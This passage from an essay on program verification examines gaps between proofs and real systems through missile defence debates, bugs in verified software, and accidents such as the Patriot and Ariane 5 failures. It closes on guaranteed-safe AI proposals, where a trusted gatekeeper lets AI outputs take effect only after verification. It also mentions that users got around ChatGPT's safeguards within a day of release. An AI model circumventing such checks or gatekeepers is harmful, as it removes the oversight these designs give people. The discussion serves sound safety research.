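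The AT&T example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a program of that length can't work, but a weaker answer to the worry about the world model. Smith himself had named telephone traffic as something companies model impressively well, and callers, unlike an attacker, don't change their behaviour to defeat the system.

McCarthy saw the difficulty and wrote that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty in the models of the physical environment and of enemy weapons. He wanted a simulated environment in a form that proofs could use, which would have made the world model explicit so that other people could look for mistakes in it. He also wanted the simulation to be more demanding than the real world "is expected to be", but this helps only as far as the expectations are right. His point that the requirements were undetermined supports both sides, because without settled requirements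 nobody in 1985 could show that the software was impossible or write the specification for a proof.

The SDI office also relied on simulation. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) quotes Commander James Offutt, the office's deputy director for battle management. He agreed that programs written with the techniques of the time would probably be unreliable, but he was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

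The panel that Parnas had left gave a more detailed reply. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepts that nobody could test the whole system except in a war, and calls battle management and communications the "paramount strategic defense problem". The panel criticised contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating computing as an extra that would make up less than 5% of the cost. But it concluded that engineers could build the software within several years if they changed the structure of the system.

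An earlier study had described an ideal system with a central file that tracked every object, and the contractors had followed that description closely. The panel preferred groups of satellites that made most decisions for themselves. Without tight coordination, two groups might fire at the same warhead or leave gaps in coverage, but the panel estimated that such coordination would improve performance by only about 20%. Looser coordination would make the system simpler and let engineers judge the whole by testing a part.

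The panel compared this with the country's nuclear missiles, which nobody has tested all at once either. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can assume that about 80% of those missiles would do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction doesn't generally cause another's.

This reasoning holds only if the groups fail independently. If every group uses the same incorrect model of what a decoy looks like, they would all fail together, like duplicate processors with a shared design error. A group that stops 80% of warheads in tests against American decoys might do far worse against Soviet ones.

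A layered defence offers some protection against this. The panel noted that even if sensors can't tell heavy warheads from light decoys in space, the two separate once they start to enter the atmosphere. The enemy can't easily change that, so it is a much safer assumption than any guess about how decoys will look. But the last phase of the defence may be as short as 40 seconds.

The two sides also had different goals in mind. According to Adams, Parnas took Reagan's words literally, while Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, believed that any progress towards missile defence would be a major accomplishment. The panel expected the first deployments only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. Some errors in the world model would undermine a claim that the system will stop all the warheads, but not a claim that it will probably stop many of them. The dispute continued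 in 1988, when Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software would cause a catastrophic failure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* reports this finding and rejects it.

### Bridges depend on partial models too

Smith's premises imply that a proof can't make anyone certain of what a system will do in the world, because every model leaves something out and the proof connects the program only to the model. The same limit applies to the calculations for a bridge or an aircraft, which leave out most facts about the wind and the steel, yet people cross bridges without worrying. If missile defence deserves less trust, there must be some further reason.

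Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, rejected the premise that every model distorts its subject, arguing that a description can be partial and still entirely true. A one-tenth scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is a copy, and it can mislead because its weight and materials differ from those of the real aircraft. But someone who counts five oranges in a bowl hasn't made a copy of them, and leaving out their colour doesn't make the count less accurate.

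He also borrowed an objection that the philosopher George Berkeley made to John Locke. If people could know the world only through copies, they could never compare a copy with the original to tell whether it was a good one. Engineers do make such comparisons, so they must have some direct knowledge of the world, and they can sometimes put that knowledge straight into a specification.

Ladkin concluded that people can prove some systems correct, such as a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, as long as the hardware works. A proof can still be possible when a system has human operators, because the specification can say what the system will do if they follow their instructions. However, he agreed with Smith that it may be impossible to establish precisely whether a drug dispenser or a missile early-warning system does what people want. He called requirements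 "the logical weak point" and said that bridges have the same weakness in a milder form.

He is right that leaving something out is different from getting it wrong, but this doesn't answer Smith's objection to the guarantee. The statement "Meteors can cause radar echoes" is true even though it leaves out the moon. But an early-warning system needs a statement that covers every possible cause, such as "Any strong echo that doesn't come from a meteor or the atmosphere comes from a missile", and this one is false because the moon can also cause strong echoes. Guarantees about effects usually depend on at least one assumption that nothing has been left out, such as the assumption that the tank has only one pipe.

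Bridge engineers also have to assume that they haven't forgotten anything important, but they have good reasons to think so. People have built many bridges, and the ones that fell down showed what to add to the list. Engineers can load-test a new bridge before it opens, then inspect and repair it afterwards. They can also build in a safety margin. Parnas explains in his first essay why margins work so well in older branches of engineering. Within a component's normal operating range, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, so a slightly heavier lorry bends a beam slightly more. The tank also has this property, but software often lacks it. A program that sorts objects into warheads and decoys could misclassify an object because it looks slightly different to a sensor.

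SDI's designers would have had little experience with similar systems to draw on, no realistic trial and no time for repairs. They would also have faced an opponent with every reason to look for whatever they had left out. Most of these premises, which make missile defence a worse case than a bridge, come from Parnas. Smith contributes one by borrowing Terry Winograd's idea of "systematic domains", in which people can list the relevant objects and relationships fairly clearly in advance. Warehouse stock is an example, and so, to a lesser degree, are the paths of aircraft approaching an airport, but conflict between people is not.

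People can have confidence in software even when it faces an opponent. Military aircraft also face enemies who try to surprise them, and the aircraft's software is no more continuous than SDI's would have been. But crews can practise in near-combat conditions, and programmers can correct the software between missions. The Thule staff had time to doubt the alarm, and engineers then had time to correct the system. For this reason, Smith wanted treaties that would slow weapons down. He thought a person with only a few seconds to decide would be no safer than a computer.

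## Do the two gaps differ in kind?

Fetzer objected to what people claimed about physical computers, and Smith to what they assumed about the moon, tractors and enemy missiles. If these are the same problem, success with one gives some reason to hope for success with the other. If they differ in kind, the long effort that extended proofs from source code down to logic gates is weak evidence that similar work could extend them to a city street.

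### The case for one problem

Barwise saw the dispute over Fetzer's article as a new instance of an old puzzle about how mathematics, which deals with abstractions, can help anyone understand physical things. He described two ways it does. People can write down axioms that seem true of the world, as in the geometry of lines and triangles, and work out what follows. More often, they build a model out of numbers, sets or functions and prove theorems about it. The consequences are true of the world if the axioms are, and the theorems match the facts if the model fits closely enough. For processors and planets alike, there is usually no way to prove that these conditions hold.

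People can still have good reasons to believe that a model fits. Sometimes they know why it fits, because they built the thing it describes. More often they know only that its predictions have been right so far. Barwise thought a proof about a computer deserved as much trust as any other theorem in applied mathematics with equally good evidence for its model. Richard Dudley, a mathematician who wrote to him about the article, compared this to predicting a satellite's orbit, which someone might do very accurately without claiming to have proved where the satellite will be.

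Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it describes. He thought Fetzer avoided this mistake with computers but made it with proofs. Fetzer adopted the logicians' definition of a proof as a list of formulas in which each follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. That definition is a mathematical model of proof, and it leaves out things mathematicians routinely do, such as proving one case and observing that the others follow by symmetry. A model can therefore fail to match what it describes even when that is a piece of mathematics.

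Fetzer's later article *The Role of Models in Computer Science* (1999) also fits this view. Rapaport (2012) lists it under Smith's paper in the bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?*. Fetzer's article starts from Smith's idea that a specification models a problem and a program models a possible solution. Fetzer added that programming languages are models too. A high-level language models an abstract machine, and a low-level language models a physical one. He concluded that programmers need models embedded in other models. If so, the tank's inflow limit and the processor's instruction set are both descriptions that somebody has to compare with a physical thing.

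In the two-step scheme, too, the machine model and the world model are premises, and a guarantee about the water holds only if both are true.

### The case for two problems

Barwise was much more optimistic about models of computers, which he considered "in above average shape", than about models of their surroundings. This is why he separated program correctness from computer system correctness. A program can carry out its algorithm perfectly and still be useless if the job needed a different algorithm. Barwise complained that people seldom checked for this. They had fewer tools for doing so, and they could easily forget they were relying on a model when nobody had written it down.

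He wrote that many bugs in released programs come from designers failing to anticipate some situation or something users would try to do, not from program errors. He called modelling a computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user. A good model of a user might have to include what she believes about the program, what she probably wants, and whether she can use a mouse quickly and accurately.

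So far, the two gaps differ only in difficulty. Jackson (2006), who devised the turnstile example with Zave, draws a sharper distinction in *What can we expect from program verification?* He argues that designers have engineered computers so that people can rely fully on formal reasoning about programs. Nobody has done this for the rest of the world. At a simple crossroads, a few rules are enough to control the traffic lights: the two directions take turns, both are red for a while in between, and they are never green together. At a large junction, the designer also needs to know the widths of the roads, the density of the traffic and how long pedestrians take to cross. Each light has its own position and neighbours, so few general rules apply to all of them.

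The computer scientist Edward Lee argues that scientists and engineers use models in opposite directions, which would explain the difference. A scientist looks for a model that fits an existing thing, such as a gas. If the gas doesn't obey Boyle's law, which relates its pressure to its volume, the law is wrong. An engineer starts with a model, such as a diagram of logic gates, and tries to build something that fits it, so a chip that doesn't match the diagram is faulty. The blogger egdaylight describes this contrast as one of the main topics of Lee's book *Plato and the Nerd* (2017). The contrast seems to put the machine model on the engineer's side and the world model on the scientist's. An owner can replace memory that doesn't behave as the machine model says it should, but when the world doesn't match the world model, the model has to be corrected.

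### How far each difference goes

Lee's own career provides a counterexample. In 1978 he programmed Intel 8080 processors to control robots that moved blood samples around a hospital laboratory. Each instruction took a known number of clock cycles, so he got the timing right by counting instructions. Modern processors run about a thousand times faster, but the time a program takes now depends on the memory system, the operating system and many other things the programmer doesn't control. Engineers therefore study a processor's timing much as they would study the weather, and if events happen in the wrong order, they blame their model. By contrast, a manufacturer built the tank's valve to shut within 20 seconds, so the owner can return it if it takes 30. Lee would prefer processors with timing that engineers can specify, and says that he and his colleagues have shown how to design them.

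A single model can also both describe the world and specify the code. Börger's *Why Programming Must Be Supported by Modeling and How?* gives the example of a blueprint for railway timetable software. Experts had to compare the blueprint with the real railway, because no mathematics could prove that the two matched, and programmers then turned it into code. The blueprint is wrong wherever it differs from the railway, and the code is wrong wherever it differs from the blueprint.

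Computers also have an advantage because they come in many copies. A manufacturer can make a million processors to one design, test some of them and learn about the rest. A trouble-free month at one road junction, by contrast, is weak evidence about a junction with a different layout. But factories also make valves and sensors in large numbers, and copies of a processor are only nearly identical. The corruption that engineers confirmed at ByteDance came from 13 faulty GPUs, and testing healthy ones would not have revealed it.

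The two gaps may also differ in whether people can list the relevant variables in advance. A processor's manual lists its registers and instructions. Jackson says there is no limit to the things that might make a statement about the physical surroundings false. In a lift, for example, the power or a switch contact might fail, the motor might burn out, the cable might snap or a floor sensor might stick. The software-safety specialist Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes, likewise writes that complex physical systems have no complete discrete mathematical models.

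But a computer is a complex physical system too. Its manual lists what the designers meant to matter, which doesn't include the charge in neighbouring rows of memory, which attackers can disturb to flip bits. Every lift failure Jackson lists is a fault in equipment designed to work, or in its power supply. His argument separates formal objects from physical ones, which groups the physical computer with the lift.

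A complete list isn't always enough either. Jackson imagines a machine tool with two motors, each of which can safely be started and stopped on its own. A verification tool might report that the motors' start and stop sequences remain safe in any combination. But if both motors start at once under full load, they could overload the power supply. Although the list included both motors, the proof relied on the assumption that they did not affect each other.

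The last proposed difference is that the surroundings may react to the system. Barwise's user has beliefs about the program, so changing the program can change what she does. An enemy might study the program to find out what it can't handle. But rain doesn't react to the program, so this difference does not apply to everything outside the computer. It also applies to some things inside the computer. A processor heats up and wears out according to the work the program gives it. Someone who attacks a computer's memory is responding to its design, and attackers have no reason to prefer a weakness in one model over a weakness in the other.

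Computers usually do better than their surroundings on all four counts, so Barwise was right to worry more about the surroundings. But a valve is more like a processor than a saboteur, and none of the differences lines up exactly with the boundary between the computer and its surroundings. The two gaps differ in degree, often greatly, and how much an assumption deserves trust depends on what it is about.

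### Where does the computer end?

Dudley also complained in the letter that Barwise had misquoted Hoare. Hoare had written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment", and Barwise had left out those four words. Dudley took the environment to include the hardware and software on which the program runs. Barwise admitted the omission but replied that "environment" was ambiguous. It could mean the physical environment, or a mathematical model of whatever aspects of the physical environment were "omitted from the model of the computer itself".

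If the environment is whatever the computer's model omits, its boundary depends on who is modelling. Jackson concedes that his distinction "isn't rigorous", and notes that a file system has to allow for disk errors. Someone writing a file system would treat the disk as part of the environment, while someone writing a spreadsheet on top of that file system would treat the disk as part of the computer.

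Whether a faulty sensor counts as a fault in the machine or in its surroundings likewise depends on what the machine includes. Suppose the tank's sensor reads 10 cm too low. The last reading below 4.90 m can then come when the water is just under 5.00 m, and the worst case becomes 5.06 m. Jackson describes the four-variable model, by Parnas and Jan Madey, which separates three relations. The first connects the true level to the number the computer receives, the second connects that number to the signal the computer sends, and the third connects the signal to what the valve does. The program is responsible only for turning the number into a signal, so the bad reading is a fault in the surroundings. But a company that sells the computer and sensor in one box might promise to send the shut signal within 10 seconds of the true level reaching 4.92 m. The same bad sensor would then be a fault in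 the machine, though the water could still reach 5.06 m.

Now suppose the controller sounds an alarm and a human operator has to open a drain. Most analysts would put the operator in the world model. Someone studying the waterworks as a whole could instead treat the written procedure as a program and the operator as the machine that runs it, so that missing an alarm is like skipping an instruction. The analogy is limited because nobody built the operator to follow the procedure, and a good operator may depart from it when it doesn't suit the situation.

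A password checker that leaks information through its timing is harder to classify. The delay occurs inside the computer, but it does harm only because someone outside measures it. A proof of secrecy might fail because the machine model omits timing, or because the model includes timing but the proof assumes that nobody outside can measure it accurately. If the specification required correct answers but not secrecy, the leak is an intention gap.

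The assumption that a controller has no network connection can also fail in two ways. A technician might plug in a laptop, or the circuit board might contain a wireless chip that the machine model leaves out. An intruder could send the same command by either route.

### A rule for classifying failures

Comparing failures requires a fixed boundary between the computer and its surroundings. From here on, "the computer" means the hardware that stores and runs the program, up to the points where signals enter and leave, plus any underlying software that the proof assumes to be correct, such as a compiler or operating system. The surroundings include sensors, valves, cables, other machines and people.

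To classify a failure, we can imagine replacing the physical computer with one that matches the machine model exactly. If this prevents the failure, there was a machine-model gap. If the system still violates its requirement, there was a world-model gap. If it meets the requirement and people are still unhappy with the result, there was an intention gap. This test works only when the program has a sound proof, because an ordinary programming mistake would also remain after the replacement, and it is none of these gaps.

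A perfect computer would still act on the bad sensor reading, wait for the inattentive operator and obey the command from the technician's laptop, so these are world-model gaps. It would not contain the unlisted wireless chip or leak secrets through a channel missing from the model, so those are machine-model gaps.

Some failures need both gaps. Suppose a stray particle changes the tank's threshold from 490 to 491 on a day when rain raises the inflow to 0.025 cubic metres a second, or 2.5 mm of water level. With only the flipped bit, the worst case is 4.99 m. With only the rain, it is 4.995 m. With both, it is over the limit:

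4.91 + 0.02 + 0.0025 × 30 = 5.005 m

A perfect computer would have prevented this overflow, but so would normal weather. It counts as both a machine-model gap and a world-model gap.

The rule can classify a neural network's error as a world-model gap, even though the network runs inside the computer. Suppose a proof about a self-driving car assumes that a network will detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, and the network misses one in fog. A perfect computer would do the same arithmetic on the same image and miss the same pedestrian, so this is a world-model gap. The proof relied on the network in the same way that the tank's proof relied on the sensor.

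## Which gap has caused more failures in practice?

The answer depends on which systems one counts. Researchers looking for bugs in software with a correctness proof have found most of them in unverified code next to the proved part. Under the rule above, that code usually counts as part of the computer. In fatal accidents involving computers, mistaken assumptions about an operator or a runway have been a much more common cause than a computer that departed from its design.

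### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

It is notoriously hard to write programs that keep copies of the same data consistent across several computers, even when some of the computers crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes of such programs that had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and built a tool that made the network and disk misbehave in ways the operating system allows. They found 16 bugs.

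Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system. For example, Verdi's shim saved a snapshot of the data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost both. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client's data contained any, so a client could insert extra commands.

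Three bugs were in the tools that run the verification. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the line that counts errors, so if the prover crashed, the tool missed the crash message that came later. It would then accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

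The last two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the servers to carry out each request only once, although networks sometimes deliver a request twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that removes duplicates, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the requirement part of what they had promised. In Chapar, a test meant to check that a photo had arrived checked the accompanying post instead, so it could never fail.

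Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the rules for keeping the copies consistent, although they spent more than eight months looking there. In four widely used systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 such bugs in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of such bugs in the proved systems to redundancy, since a proved component can violate its proved property only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques. Fonseca's team had warned against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems have far more features and users.

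Nine of the eleven shim bugs look like machine-model gaps, because a disk, a library, a buffer or the shim itself behaved differently from what the proof assumed. The other two, both in Chapar, are closer to world-model gaps. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but real networks lose and duplicate packets, and an old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if messages travel as the proof assumes. They suggested, among other fixes, that servers acknowledge each message, which would make the shim responsible for handling network faults.

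We can learn little about hardware from this count, because Fonseca and colleagues left faults in the hardware and the operating system out of the study. If "machine" means only the chips, most of the nine were ordinary programming mistakes in code that nobody had proved correct. World-model gaps also had few chances to appear. The theorems were about whether a group of servers gives consistent answers, so the network and the clients were the only parts of the outside world that the researchers could have modelled wrongly.

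### Random programs and a verified compiler

Compilers are a good test of the machine model because their work is almost entirely internal to the computer. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues described a tool they wrote to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without a warning at least once.

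CompCert was one of the 11. Six of its bugs were in the front end, the part that reads the C source, which CompCert's own proof did not yet cover. One affected a program that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the compiled program returned false. Someone who had proved a C program correct and then compiled it with CompCert would have had a machine-model gap, because the program's proof would have assumed a correct compiler.

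Two more bugs came from an error in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a signed number, so the number can't go below −32,768. The description left out this limit, and the compiler produced an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it, so nobody ended up with a faulty program.

Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes, but none of the errors in the middle stages of compilation that they had found in all the other compilers. They spent about six years of processor time trying to make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code, and failed. They would have missed a mistake shared by every compiler, though they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

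### When somebody attacks the assumptions

Both teams generated unusual inputs to see whether anything would break. An attacker can be more selective. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on the fine print of security proofs, describes several cases in which a proof remained valid but its model of the hardware turned out to be incomplete.

In November 2012 the seL4 kernel's developers completed their secrecy proof, which does not cover timing. They warned that it might also miss a channel in some part of the processor that the kernel never reads, for example after a careless adaptation to a new processor. Within a month a colleague, Anna Lyons, found such a channel on the processor for which they had already verified the kernel. The processor records whether a program has reserved a place in memory, and seL4 did not clear this record when switching between programs, so one program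 could leave a signal for the next. The developers then used a more complete model of the processor to search for other channels of this kind.

The Spectre attack, published in January 2018, affected many more machines. Many modern processors can read past the end of a list even when the program first checks that the position lies inside it. They predict the result of the check and start reading before it finishes. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the result, but the early read leaves traces in the cache that an attacker can measure. Processors had worked this way for years, so before the public knew about this machine-model gap, it was present in an enormous number of computers that were working as designed.

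Software with correctness proofs has also withstood attacks. In 2013 professional attackers hired by the US defence research agency DARPA took over an unmanned Boeing helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. Engineers rebuilt its software on the seL4 kernel, and in February 2017 it flew again while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. The kernel kept the infected parts from interfering with the rest.

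A well-known attack on Wi-Fi depended on a different weakness. When a device joins a network protected by WPA2, the security standard of the time, the device and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a key. A proof published in 2005 showed that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still read some of the traffic by blocking the fourth message. The access point then sends the third message again, and the device installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.

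The reset matters because the key and the counter together produce the stream of digits that hides each packet. When two packets use the same stream, an attacker can combine them so that the stream cancels out. If the attacker knows or guesses the content of one packet, they can then work out the other.

The attack did not contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret and neither side was mistaken about the other's identity. The proof did not cover when a device should install the key, or how often. Devices that followed the standard perfectly were vulnerable, so a machine-model gap can't explain the attack. The failure is best classed as an intention gap, because users wanted private traffic but the theorem guaranteed a secret key.

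Murray and van Oorschot also discuss a proof about WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections. The proof is about a modified version of the protocol, to which the researchers had added a message so that standard proof techniques would apply. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the original version that people use. None of the three gaps describes this problem.

### Deaths, spacecraft errors and requirements

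Most safety-critical computers run software without a correctness proof. In *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie estimated that computer-related accidents had killed about 1,100 people worldwide up to the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. He attributed more than 90% of the deaths to problems in the interaction between people and computers, about 4% to physical causes such as electromagnetic interference, and about 3% to software errors.

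These percentages depend heavily on a few disasters. Three per cent of 1,100 is about 33 deaths, and 28 of those came from the Patriot failure described below. The human–computer group includes the 290 people on an Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 by an American warship whose crew had misread information from their computerised equipment. AcaWiki's *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* summarises a 1996 paper in which Hoare attributed only 10 of several thousand deaths to software errors, a count that can't include the 28 Patriot deaths.

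The largest category doesn't correspond neatly to one gap. A designer who wrongly assumes that operators will notice a warning has created a world-model gap. If the designer never considered what operators needed to know, the requirement itself was probably deficient. *Software for Dependable Systems* (US National Research Council, 2007) cautions against automatically treating failures that involve operators as user error, because the design may also be at fault. Under any of these readings, the machine-model gap explains very few of these deaths.

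Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993) examined 387 software errors that engineers had found at an earlier stage, while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The dangerous ones arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed or because programmers had misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the system. The study is evidence of the mistakes engineers make, but since testing caught these errors, it doesn't show which kinds destroy spacecraft.

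Nancy Leveson makes the strongest claim of this kind. In a magazine column quoted by egdaylight, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She has analysed accidents for decades, and her paper *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004) examines five expensive losses. One was Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown and shut off the engines. Engineers knew the legs could produce such a signal, but the software requirements did not mention it.

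Another of the five accidents fits the claim less well. A Titan rocket launched in 1999 put its satellite into a useless orbit because somebody had typed a constant with the decimal point in the wrong place, even though the requirement for that number was correct. Cases like these show how often a pattern recurs among accidents that experts choose to study, but they can't show how common it is among accidents in general.

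Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT (not the Jackson of the turnstile example), attributed under 3% of software failures to bugs in code and over 90% to poor understanding of requirements in a lecture slide (Jackson 2007), without naming a source. The numbers are suspiciously close to MacKenzie's. If they came from him, someone replaced his category "human–computer interaction" with "requirements".

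Leveson's claim also combines two of the gaps. Mars Polar Lander's requirements were unsafe because they relied on a false assumption about the sensors, which is a world-model gap. The water tank's requirements were unsafe because nobody had asked for clean water, which is an intention gap. Her claim is good evidence that machine-model gaps cause few accidents, but it doesn't show which of the other two causes more.

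### Four accidents

The rule for classifying failures assumes that a program has a sound proof, but none of the systems below had one for the property that failed. We can still ask what a proof would have had to assume and which of those assumptions was false.

**Dhahran, 1991.** On 25 February an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery nearby had failed to track it. The US General Accounting Office explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer cut them off, which made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

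3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong part of the sky.

A proof that used exact arithmetic would have had a machine-model gap, while one that used the computer's real arithmetic could have succeeded only by assuming that someone restarted the system every few hours. That assumption would have been reasonable for mobile use against aircraft, the use the designers had in mind, but it was false at Dhahran. Officials had warned users four days earlier that very long running times could cause trouble, but didn't say how long was too long. The mathematician Robert Skeel gave a third explanation in 1992, which makes the cause an ordinary programming mistake. An update had introduced a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the program but not in others, and the timing errors would mostly have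 cancelled out if the program had used the same inaccurate conversion everywhere.

In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a tailwind, ran off the end and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft's computers blocked reverse thrust until both main landing legs carried weight. They also kept the wing panels that help slow a plane retracted until both legs carried weight or the wheels were turning fast. The precaution made sense, since a thrust reverser that opened in flight had brought down a Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991 and killed 223 people. But the Warsaw pilots, expecting a crosswind, had landed fast and slightly tilted. The left leg touched down about nine seconds after the right, and the wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up.

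The computers worked as designed. The designers had assumed that an aircraft's landing gear would compress or its wheels would spin up soon after it touched down, and on that day neither happened soon enough. The late braking was a clear case of a world-model gap. However, the Polish investigators were asking why the aircraft crashed, and they named the crew's decisions as the cause.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996, destroying four scientific satellites. Its navigation software came from the smaller Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number went over that limit. Engineers had protected four of the seven conversions at risk but not this one, partly to save processing time and partly because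 they believed the value could never get so large, which was true on Ariane 4.

The navigation unit responded to the error by shutting down. A backup was running the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second before. The official inquiry board traced this response to a habit in the Ariane programme of preparing only for random hardware failures. If a chip breaks, switching to an identical unit is a good plan, but both units contained the same false belief about the trajectory. The engineers had protected the rocket against a machine-model gap, and that protection turned a harmless number into the loss of the rocket. (The routine wasn't even doing anything useful after lift-off.)

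A false assumption about the trajectory is a world-model gap, but the board blamed errors in the software's specification and design. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (1997) that the real mistake was reusing the routine without a written statement of the limit it depended on.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and followed its rule for such cases, which was to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries, and Cruise recalled the software in its 950 vehicles.

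An engineering firm investigating for Cruise's lawyers found no sign that a broken computer had caused the dragging. A computer that matched its machine model exactly would have reached the same wrong conclusion from the same sensor data and moved the car. The software's picture of the surroundings was wrong, so this looks like a world-model gap. But the rule itself was also part of the problem. Whoever wrote it wanted cars to clear the road after minor collisions, and surely did not want one to move with a person underneath.

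| Accident | What a proof would have assumed | Likeliest classification | Why people could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Exact arithmetic, or a restart every few hours | Machine-model or world-model gap | The program also mixed two ways of converting time |
| Warsaw, 1993 | An aircraft on the ground soon has weight on both legs or spinning wheels | World-model gap | Investigators blamed the crew's decisions |
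| Ariane 5, 1996 | Sideways speed stays within Ariane 4's range | World-model gap | A missing check can also count as a design error |
| San Francisco, 2023 | The car correctly recognises where it has hit someone | World-model gap | The rule to pull over may not have expressed what people wanted |

### Why hardware may look better than it is

Four famous accidents are not a representative sample. People remember the Patriot and Ariane 5 partly because their causes make good lessons. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety, says that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest, and that nobody investigates the causes of the less sensational accidents. A memory error that stops a machine until someone restarts it will seldom appear in any study.

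Investigators also have to decide which causes to emphasise. MacKenzie noted that a death involving computers usually has several causes and rarely results from a design fault alone. At Warsaw, one could list the wind, the wet runway, the pilots' speed and the braking logic, and removing any of them might have prevented the crash. A safety board that wants to improve training has good reason to emphasise the pilots, while a software engineer will emphasise the braking logic.

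Software with proofs has the opposite problem, because there is so little of it. Fonseca and colleagues examined only three verified systems, which was more than anyone before them had examined. The proved part of a large system may also have nothing to do with its failure. In a mailing-list discussion that Dillinger (2016) answered in *Formal Verification*, a programmer recalled spacecraft software from the 1990s that failed in flight, although his team had verified part of it and tested it at length on the ground. Another participant reasonably asked whether that counted as a failure of formal methods.

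Finally, hardware has a good record partly because people did not trust it. Aircraft and spacecraft carry spare computers, and servers have error-correcting memory and replacement parts. If engineers had put as little effort into these protections as many of them put into questioning their assumptions about a system's surroundings, MacKenzie's figure of 4% for physical causes might have been much higher. He called this kind of effect a self-negating prophecy, because people who believe that computers are dangerous take precautions that make them safer, while confidence in their safety can have the opposite effect.

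## How do proposals for guaranteed safe AI handle each gap?

Some researchers want the developers of powerful AI systems to write down their assumptions about the surroundings, and to prove that their systems are safe if those assumptions hold. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such proposals. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee made from three components:

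- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

For the water tank, the safety specification is that the level stays below 5 m, and the verifier produces the calculation that gives 4.98 m.

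Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing can replace this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Nobody has to understand how the AI system works, because the verifier can check its outputs one at a time. A gatekeeper is a trusted component that lets an output take effect only if the check succeeds. Dalrymple and colleagues think a world model may be easier to write than an explanation of the AI system's decisions, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

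### What a certificate means at each level

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Applied to the tank, the levels look like this:

| Level | World model | What a certificate would establish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Nothing about the water beyond the test results |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The simulated tank doesn't overflow |
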